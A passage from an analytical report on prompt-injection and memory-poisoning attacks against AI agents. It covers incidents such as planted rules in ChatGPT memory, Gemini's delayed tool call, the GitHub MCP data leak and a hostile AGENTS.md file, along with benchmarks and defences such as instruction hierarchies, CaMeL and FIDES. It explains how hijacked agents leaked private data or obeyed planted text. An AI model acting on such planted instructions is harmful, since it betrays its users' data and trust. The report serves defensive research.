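OpenAI had tried to protect the memory as well. Once a chat had used a connector (a link to a service such as Gmail), it couldn't use memory, and ChatGPT wouldn't open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But a chat could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. Radware's researchers put instructions in a file, and when a user shared it with ChatGPT, the model saved a rule to read a particular email before every answer and follow the instructions in it. The web addresses were in the email, so the saved rule didn't need to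 contain any.

Radware says it reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. The researchers also had ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to each one, which would let the attack spread through a company.

Google had a similar protection in Gemini, which generally wouldn't use its memory tool while processing an outside document. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger got around it by delaying the tool call until the user replied. A planted instruction made Gemini include in its summary of the document a command to save certain facts if the user replied with a word such as "yes". When the user did, Gemini treated the reply as permission and recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Dash and colleagues later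 included this kind of conditional command in MPBench.

Google judged both the likelihood and the impact to be low. The victim does have to give Gemini a hostile document and continue the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves something. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual user could still be significant. A slightly wrong address for Ana would be harder to spot in a list of saved facts than a false age.

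### Disputes over who should fix the flaw

OpenAI and Microsoft could change their own products. Responsibility is less clear when an attack passes through several parties' software and each part works as designed.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents that connect to GitHub, a site where developers store code, through its official MCP server. The company set up an account with one public project and several private ones, then filed a bug report on the public project that contained planted instructions. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports, the model read the planted one, fetched information from the private projects and published it in a proposed change to the public project. The leaked details included the demonstration user's salary and plans to move to South America.

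The agent acted as a confused deputy: it used its user's access on the attacker's behalf. Invariant concludes that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching its server. It suggests limiting an agent to one project per session. That would have stopped this leak, but it would also block legitimate work that spans projects. By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call, though Invariant notes that many users choose to allow all calls and stop monitoring them.

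Cisco, the network equipment company, tested an attack called MemoryTrap on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attack began with ordinary malicious software. A user asked the agent to set up a project and approved installing the packages it needed. One package ran a script that rewrote the agent's global settings and its memory files for every project. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, so the false entries had the same standing as the developer's own instructions. When the researchers asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it directly in the project's shared source code and gave no warning.

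From version 2.1.50, Anthropic keeps user memories out of the system prompt. According to Cisco, Anthropic also maintains that scripts running with the user's permissions may change memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This argument has some merit, as did Microsoft's reply about local MCP servers, because the hostile script is already running on the user's computer. Changing the memory lets the attacker keep giving the user bad advice after the installation, and the advice appears to come from the agent itself. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory could also reach other users and sub-agents. Cisco's published test showed it persisting across one user's projects and sessions.

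A sharper dispute concerns Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser. Manifold Security's report on it was one of four pieces of research on attacking agents that appeared within about ten days in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but doesn't check that the click is genuine. Another extension can fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. Claude receives what looks like a normal request from its user, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive it with planted text.

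The Hacker News (2026) explains that the attack works only if the other extension can already run scripts on Claude's website, and that by default the user must still approve the task. Claude skips this approval for users who have told it to act without asking. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had restricted outside callers to the fixed tasks. It acknowledged Manifold's two reports and closed both as resolved, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) cites the researchers' objection that the May change limited what callers could request but not who could make requests. TechRadar adds that Anthropic classed the second finding as informational, and that Manifold found the relevant code unchanged eight releases later.

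### Where the cases agree and differ

In most of these attacks, the agent could read text from an outsider and also had access to something the outsider wanted. The attacks differ most in how much the victim had to do. EchoLeak worked once the user asked an ordinary question, whereas MemoryTrap required the user to install a hostile package, which was already dangerous before agents existed. Readers can therefore infer little about either attack from the other's severity score.

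The fixes mostly blocked one particular route for getting data out or reduced the authority of the planted text. The next attacker only has to find another route, as Radware did.

Detecting an attack also helps only if the agent does so before acting on it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes Salt Labs' tests of Manus, a general-purpose agent connected to Gmail. Manus recognised unencoded instructions hidden in an email and warned its owner. When the researchers hid harmless code in an unusual encoding, Manus ran the code on its server while trying to decode it, and gave the warning afterwards. Meta has since patched the flaw through its bug bounty programme, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*.

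### Attempts on real users

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, told IT Pro in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that memory poisoning is still mainly something researchers demonstrate, which gives organisations time to prepare. Forcepoint's warning, which prompted the article, fits his description because its proof of concept used an example travel assistant, as IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports.

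The best evidence against Kasabji's view comes from Microsoft (2026), which examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found that 31 companies, one of which sold security products, had used 50 different prompts to try to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. The companies had typically put the prompts behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the attack arrived as the user's request. The prompt asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for making such buttons is available.

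These were attempts on real users, so memory poisoning is no longer confined to research. But every sender was a legitimate business promoting itself, and Microsoft counted the prompts, not the users whose assistants had saved them. Microsoft says that how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Kasabji's judgement therefore still holds for criminals, but not for marketers.

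Criminals have shown more interest in planting instructions for immediate use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. The hidden text and the tools are evidence of intent, but they don't show that any agent has made a payment.

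The case closest to a criminal attack on a real victim comes from Forever Security, which says it found a hostile file named AGENTS.md in a customer's downloads folder, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Coding agents look for files with this name and treat them as standing instructions. This one was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions to install a malicious package and send away session tokens, which let their holder use an account without the password.

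The company says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It couldn't determine how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it. Its researchers reproduced the attack with both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If the account is right, someone attacked a real customer through an agent. But the account comes from one company, covers one machine, and doesn't establish that the attacker gained anything.

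### How common are successful attacks?

Published cases are a poor guide to how often these attacks work. Researchers publish the attacks that succeed and seldom say how many products they tried without success, so seven successes don't give a success rate. Several of the companies that found these flaws also sell protection against them. They tend to choose well-known products, whose vendors are more likely to run bug bounty programmes and issue fixes. A small company's internal assistant may be much easier to attack and never appear in a report.

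The lack of known victims is weak evidence too. Suppose that someone detects a fraction d of successful attacks and makes a fraction r of the detected ones public. If the attacks are independent, the chance that N successful attacks leave no public case at all is

P(no public case) = (1 − d × r)ᴺ

With invented values of d = 0.05 and r = 0.2, all 100 of 100 successful attacks would go unreported about 37% of the time. The true values may well be low, because several of these attacks were designed to leave little trace. EchoLeak's email contained an instruction that Copilot never mention it, and a user would have seen at most a broken image. In ShadowLeak, the request never passed through the victim's network, so an employer that found nothing in its logs could not conclude that its mail was safe.

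## Can the model be taught to ignore planted instructions?

Training can make a model much less likely to obey the stranger's email, but it hasn't yet made any leading model immune. Developers want the assistant to read the request to send out Friday's calendar entries, treat it as information rather than an instruction, and carry on arranging the meeting. They train models to rank instructions by source and to resist example attacks, and many add a separate classifier that reads tool results before the model does.

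### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that attackers can hijack models because models often give a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. They proposed an explicit order of priority, so that when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the more trusted source and ignores the other. In the meeting example, the developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, then anything a tool returns.

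*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer defines the levels and marks each piece of text with its level, using either special tokens or a vector added to every token. The developer then builds training examples in which instructions at different levels conflict, and trains the model to give the response that follows the higher-level instruction. One example might contain the request to move Ana's meeting and the stranger's request for the calendar, with a target response that moves the meeting and sends the stranger nothing.

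Wallace and colleagues generated such conflicts automatically. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends their scheme from three levels to five, they trained GPT-3.5 first on sample answers and then with human feedback. They reported a drastic gain in robustness, even against kinds of attack absent from the training data, and "minimal degradations on standard capabilities".

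Tests of standard capabilities may miss a drawback that matters more for agents. A model that ignores every instruction in a tool result can't work through a to-do list in a shared document, even when the user asks it to. If the model makes exceptions, it has to infer which instructions the user meant it to follow, and an attacker can try to influence that inference.

The ranking also works only if the labels are right and the model follows them. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy* hypothesizes that a label added only at the input weakens as the text passes through the model's layers. That would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that writing style can override role labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes a different failure: the software around the model rebuilds outside text at a higher instruction level, so the model obeys the attacker even though it ranks its instructions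 correctly. Similarly, Claude Code used to load memory files into the system prompt, which gave the entries Cisco planted in those files a higher instruction level.

### Training on attacked examples

StruQ uses just two levels, an instruction field and a data field. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes it as a system of structured queries, in which delimiters and special tokens mark where each piece of text came from. The developer trains the model on examples in which the data field sometimes contains a planted instruction and the correct answer always responds to the instruction field alone. Software strips the special tokens out of the data, so an outsider can't forge a boundary by typing those tokens.

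SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, also shows the model what it should avoid. Each attacked input x comes with two answers, y⁺, which does what the user asked, and y⁻, which obeys the planted instruction. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good answer over the bad one by more than it did originally. The developers of both methods reported large drops in attack success with little loss of general quality. Neither method helps an operator who rents a model and can't retrain it, because a model without this training has no particular reason to respect the markers.

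Large developers now generate the attacks automatically. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, and trains its new models to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. A model trained only to resist attacks could learn to stop work at the first odd sentence.

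Training a model on more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which it gave a weaker one in three of four tests. A large collection may repeat the same attack thousands of times in slightly different words, and the model then learns to resist that attack very well and the others hardly at all.

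### Screening what the tools return

A classifier is usually a smaller model, trained on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. It estimates the probability that each tool result contains an attack, and the software withholds the result or stops the agent if that probability passes a threshold. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude include probes that look for injections in what the model reads and a second classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. VentureBeat reports that when an adaptive attacker had one attempt at Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, safeguards cut the success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%.

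The classifier also blocks some harmless text. If it withheld Ana's message, the assistant would never learn about the dentist and might book the meeting for nine. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more messages like Ana's. In one of the tests Zorz describes, an agent screened by the classifier PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack, though some of that loss may come from the attack rather than the screening. Classifiers trained to spot instructions also have little to detect in a false fact, as the memory experiments showed.

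### How AgentDojo measures resistance

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, has become the standard benchmark for measuring an agent's resistance to planted instructions together with its usefulness. It gives the agent simulated tools, such as mail or banking, and pairs each user task in a set with each of several injected tasks. A user task might be to move Thursday's meeting, and an injected task, hidden in an email, might be to send the calendar to a stranger. Code then checks whether the agent completed each task.

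This gives three scores: the share of user tasks the agent finishes when nobody attacks it, the share of attacked pairs in which it finishes the user's task, and the share of attacked pairs in which it carries out the injected task. The figures below are invented, for 10 user tasks and 5 injected tasks, which make 50 pairs.

| Agent | User tasks finished, no attack | User tasks finished under attack | Injected tasks carried out |
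|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8 of 10 | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Screen that blocks much of the mail | 4 of 10 | 18 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Refuses every request | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The agent that refuses everything is the best of the three if we measure only attack success. The screen also does very well on this measure, but it halves the work done on an ordinary day. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a weak model can also have a low attack success rate just because it can't carry out the injected task.

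AgentDojo comes with hand-written injections that do not adapt to the defence being tested. Most papers that propose a defence report its results against these injections.

### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences this way on 100 of InjecAgent's cases. It used two small models, Vicuna-7B with a ReAct prompt and Llama3-8B trained to call tools.

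With no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Most defences lowered these figures, and fine-tuning on examples of resisted attacks brought Vicuna's rate down to 12%. Once the researchers adapted the attacks, more than 50% succeeded against every defence they tested on either model. A trained detector that had caught 61% of the fixed attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. The researchers had full access to the models and defences, which an outsider attacking a commercial product wouldn't have. They also didn't measure how the defences affected ordinary work.

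Later tests needed less access and reached similar conclusions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes studies from autumn 2025 that got past defences that had held against fixed attacks, and reports that the newest models are still vulnerable to adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapted attacks to ten defences using few queries. PIGuard, the classifier that did poorly against planted memories, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. Some defences still protected the agent, especially those that restrict the system around the model.

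*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defences meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary code that searched each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, such code can guard a secret more easily than it can supervise an agent, because the text to search for is known in advance.

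The weakness of fixed tests follows from what they measure. If F is the set of attacks in the benchmark and A is everything an attacker could send, then

highest success rate in A ≥ highest success rate in F

because F is part of A. A high score on a fixed test proves that a defence fails. A low score shows only that the defence stops the attacks on the list, some of which its developers may have used in designing it.

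An adaptive test that finds no successful attack doesn't show that a model is robust either. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against injection, tested its models with an automated adaptive attacker. For most configurations, the attacker never had a success to learn from, so its search never got started. The paper therefore doesn't present the result as evidence of robustness, and it claims protection only against fixed attacks.

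### What the leading models achieve

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack anonymous models, and it builds benchmarks from the attacks they submit. These attacks are a mixture of the two kinds, because people adapted them to the contest models but the benchmark replays them unchanged on other models. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's largest safety gains in agent work were in resisting injection. The table gives the chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

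| Model | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. This version of the benchmark had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

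OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different selection of Gray Swan's attacks, 1,810 in all. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against a version of Astra with safeguards and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate in Anthropic's table was 20.0%, so the two tests are not interchangeable, and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol. These are averages per query and don't account for repeated attempts. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the same system that OpenAI uses in training, so the result may overstate Astra's resistance. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them.

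Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. According to the Space Lab, attacks on the model alone succeeded 3.70% of the time, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its title from the second result. But if the scenarios were a random sample, a system that failed in 2.3% of all such scenarios would still have a 5% chance of passing all 129.

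The setting matters as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result is therefore little help in judging how well a mail assistant would resist.

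The newest independent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Nvidia publishes that model's weights for anyone to run, so a company could build the meeting assistant on it without the safeguards a hosted service might add.

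A low attack success rate can overstate how well a model separates instructions from data. A model that would follow other planted instructions might refuse to make a bank transfer because it recognises the request as theft. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* recommends also testing with harmless planted instructions, which give the model no such reason to refuse.

### One per cent, a hundred times

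An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. As with a planted memory that gets a new chance in every session, the risk adds up. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% over 100 attempts would require a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

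Real attempts are rarely independent, and the dependence can help or hinder the attacker. The three invented cases below all have an average success rate of 1%.

| Where the 1% comes from | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| One assistant in 100 obeys every attempt, and the rest obey none | 1% |
| Every attempt is an independent draw | 63% |
| Exactly one of 100 texts works, and the attacker tries them all | 100% |

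Published results lie between the first two cases. In November 2025, Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and further attempts on a hard one mostly fail.

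The formula still isn't a safe upper limit. A real attacker can learn from each failure and change the next text, which moves the odds towards the third case. Attackers also differ in skill. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, but together they did so 157,308 times. Some of the others may have made only a few attempts, but an average rate per attempt is a poor guide to what the best attackers can do.

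Linked outcomes also change how the harm is spread. If an attacker sends one text to 100 users of the same assistant, and each has a 1% chance of falling victim, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the outcomes are linked. They probably are linked, because all the assistants run the same model. Most such mailings would then hijack no mailboxes, and an occasional one would hijack many at once.

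### How low is low enough?

Anthropic's stated aim is for agents to handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk", though its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* also calls injection "far from a solved problem". On this view, agents can take on more kinds of work as the rate of successful injections falls. Companies already accept a similar risk when they give mailboxes to employees who sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, because the work is worth more than the expected loss.

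The opposing argument is that security engineers don't accept a known flaw that works one time in 100. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection however often the attacker tries. If each attack on a model has a fixed probability p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p above zero, this shrinks towards zero as n grows, so an attacker who can keep retrying will eventually succeed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that injection may never be fully solved.

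Much depends on whether the attacker really can retry for free. Suppose the operator notices each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the sender for good. An attacker who keeps going until one side wins succeeds with probability

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.01, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually if nobody is watching (d = 0), but succeeds only about 9% of the time if the operator notices one failure in ten (d = 0.1). This supports David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls. The 9% figure assumes that the attacker can't come back under another name, which is doubtful for email.

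The comparison with employees is weaker than it looks, because a fraudster who fools one employee usually has to start again with the next, while a text that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy. An attack success rate of 2% within 15 attempts may well be tolerable for an assistant that can only suggest meeting times, since the user can correct a bad suggestion. It isn't tolerable for an assistant that strangers can write to at no cost and that can send contracts or pay invoices unsupervised, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

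## Can the parts be arranged so that a deceived model does little harm?

Several designs come close to ensuring that a deceived model does little harm by having ordinary software decide which actions untrusted text can lead to. On AgentDojo, the strictest of them have cut the attack success rate from 17–31% to under 1%, though most also complete fewer tasks. These designs assume, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun urge operators to, that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Training and classifiers still help, but the agent's safety no longer depends on them.

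### What changes in the ReAct loop

A ReAct agent chooses its next action from π(aₜ | cₜ), so any text in the context cₜ can influence that choice. The stricter designs break this link. If kₜ is the part of the context that comes from trusted sources, such as the user's request, the choice of tool follows

π(aₜ | kₜ)

Outside text may still supply a value, such as the time of a meeting, but it can no longer freely determine what the agent does next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give a strict version of this principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They accept that such an agent can't do every task a user might want.

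These designs generally count tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description falls inside kₜ and can still influence the plan.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

In the simplest version, called plan-then-execute, the model reads only the request and the tool descriptions before writing a list of tool calls, with blanks for details it doesn't know yet. The software then locks the list. For Ana's meeting, the calls would read the calendar, search the mail, move the entry and write to Ana. The stranger's email may still persuade a model that reads it later, but the only outgoing mail on the list goes to Ana. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, a 2025 guide, points out that software can also check a finished plan against fixed policies before running any of it.

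The blanks remain open to attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that text planted in a calendar could change the body of an email that still goes to the right person. Tools that look harmless can also do harm in combination. An agent that has committed to finding and moving files could still find confidential ones and move them to a public drive.

A locked plan also fails when the next step depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to work through a to-do list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is rare for mail and calendar assistants. The classification in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) supports them, but such tasks are more common in other kinds of work. They make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks.

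### One model plans and another reads

Some blanks can only be filled by a language model, because ordinary code can't use Ana's remark about the dentist to work out when she is free. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed using two models for this. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

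The orchestrator keeps the quarantined model and the privileged model apart. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the orchestrator stores it as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can put that name in a call to the mail tool, and the orchestrator fills in the address when it runs the call. A hostile email can still deceive the quarantined model, but the privileged model, which does the planning, never receives the email's text.

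Restricting the quarantined model's output further limits what an attacker can do. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files. A separate copy of the model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. An attacker who controls a file can then only get it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a fake one.

### Ana's meeting as a CaMeL program

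CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, turns the two-model pattern into a small programming system. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it, recording where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks those records and allows or denies the call.

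The request to move Ana's meeting might produce this program:

| Line | What the program does | Sources of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the calendar for Thursday and Friday | The user's calendar |
| 2 | Look up Ana's address | The user's contacts |
| 3 | Search the mail for messages about Friday | Ana and the stranger |
| 4 | Have the quarantined model choose a free time that suits Ana | The calendar, Ana and the stranger |
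| 5 | Move the entry to that time | A confirmation from the calendar tool |
| 6 | Mail the new time to Ana | A confirmation from the mail tool |

The stranger's request for Friday's calendar entries arrives at line 3, and the quarantined model reads it at line 4. Even if the request completely deceives that model, the transfer that worked on the ReAct agent can't happen, because the model has no mail tool, the program expects only a time from it, and no line sends calendar entries to anyone.

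If the stranger instead claims that Ana has a new address, and line 2 of the program takes her address from the mail, then the stranger is one of the sources of the recipient at line 6. A policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call. Nikolaou and colleagues use almost the same case, a program that finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a meeting time. Their policy would block that message even if the address were correct.

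The protection depends on what the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar program that takes an address from an email and sends a reminder to it, but the policy there requires only the subject and body to be trusted. The reminder is therefore sent even though the recipient's address is still labelled untrusted.

One attack gets through even with a sensible policy. The stranger writes, in Ana's name, that she is free only at 11:30. The quarantined model returns 11:30, which is a valid time, and the program moves the meeting and tells Ana. A policy that rejected any time that depends on the mail would also reject the real message about the dentist. Checking that the message came from Ana's account would stop the impostor, but it would not catch a false excuse from Ana herself.

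CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it. If line 6 violates a policy, line 5 has already moved the meeting by the time CaMeL detects it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines all paths through a program before running it and sends any violation back to the planner for repair. This works for rules about the order of steps or the source of a value, but rules about actual values can still be checked only when the program runs.

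The guarantee covers a single agent and may fail when agents call one another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrating agent, one that read a database of job applicants and one that sent notifications. The agents used CaMeL's control over the sequence of calls, but no policies on the data. An instruction planted in the database did not change the first two agents' programs. But the orchestrating agent included a summary of the data in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added an email that leaked the applicants' details.

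On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. None succeeded once the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

### Labels that travel with the data

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the step-by-step loop and attaches labels to everything in it. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent combines two items x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and

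readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Two policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential call only if it comes from trusted data. The second allows a call that sends information only if every recipient is permitted to read that information. For example, if only the user may read Friday's calendar entries, the software blocks any email that would send them to the stranger, even if an attacker has deceived the model.

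Labels can quickly block legitimate work. Once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes is untrusted too, and it may no longer edit the calendar. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only their names. The model can query an isolated model about a variable and read the answer, and a policy can treat the answer according to how much information it could hold. A yes or no holds one bit, and a choice among eight free slots holds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Neither can hold an address or a new instruction, but an attacker could still make the model pick a bad slot.

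The meeting example needs such an exception for another reason. The new time depends on the user's private entries, so it inherits their list of readers. Under the strict rule, the assistant could move the meeting but couldn't tell Ana the new time.

### Keeping raw results out of the main context

AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues published in February 2026, is less rigid. Its main agent still decides one step at a time, but it never receives a raw tool result. Before each call, it specifies which fields it needs, such as the hours when Ana is busy. A worker agent reads the result in a separate context and returns those fields. The software then discards the worker's context.

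A worker may call further tools, each with its own worker. If a call could change something outside the agent, a checking model compares it with the user's request, without access to the tool result that prompted it. If the checking model rejects the call, another model removes from that result anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The separate contexts matter because planted text in an ordinary ReAct agent can mislead the model at every later step. In undefended runs with four tool calls, attacks in the first result succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for attacks in the second. On GPT-4o-mini, isolation alone, without the checking and cleaning models, reduced the overall attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%, but the agent completed fewer tasks (56.10%, down from 63.54%). The full system reduced the attack success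 rate to 0.78% and completed 64.36% of tasks. Cleaning every result, whether or not the checker had flagged it, reduced the attack success rate to 0.18% but lowered task completion to 50.85%.

AgentSys doesn't rule out attacks the way CaMeL's locked program does. The main agent asks for particular fields, but the software checks only that the reply is well-formed, so a name field can hold a name followed by an instruction. The checking model doesn't review the main agent's own calls either. Attacks that another model refined over repeated attempts succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% in banking. In exchange, the agent can handle tasks in which one result determines the next step.

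### Usefulness, attacks and computation

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a newer design that takes almost every security decision away from the model. The model must commit to all calls that change something before it reads any tool result. Code then allows each of these calls only if the user's request contains the recipient, amount or other value that determines whom or what the call affects. If the value appears only in a tool result, the software asks the user.

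The table combines two sets of AgentDojo tests, one by Wen and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini and one by Xu, Liu and Nakayama on 15 mostly small open-weight models. "Tasks" is the percentage of tasks the agent completed with no attack, "attacks" is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and "tokens" is the amount of text processed relative to an undefended agent.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks | Attacks | Tokens | Open models: tasks | Attacks | Tokens |
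|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 30.7 | 1 | 59.4 | 16.7 | 1 |
| CaMeL | 30.0 | 0 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Progent | 63.4 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 43.8 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| DRIFT | 58.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 35.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| AgentSys | 64.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| CapLite | No figure | No figure | No figure | 28.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

In Progent, the agent's own model writes a list of permissions for the task. In DRIFT, it writes an expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments. Code enforces both, including any bad rules the model writes. Progent's permissions let attacks through on 14 of the 15 open models. Under attack, they also blocked between 25% and 77% of the open-model agents' attempts to change something, such as sending an email. Larger models did not write safer permissions than smaller ones in the same family.

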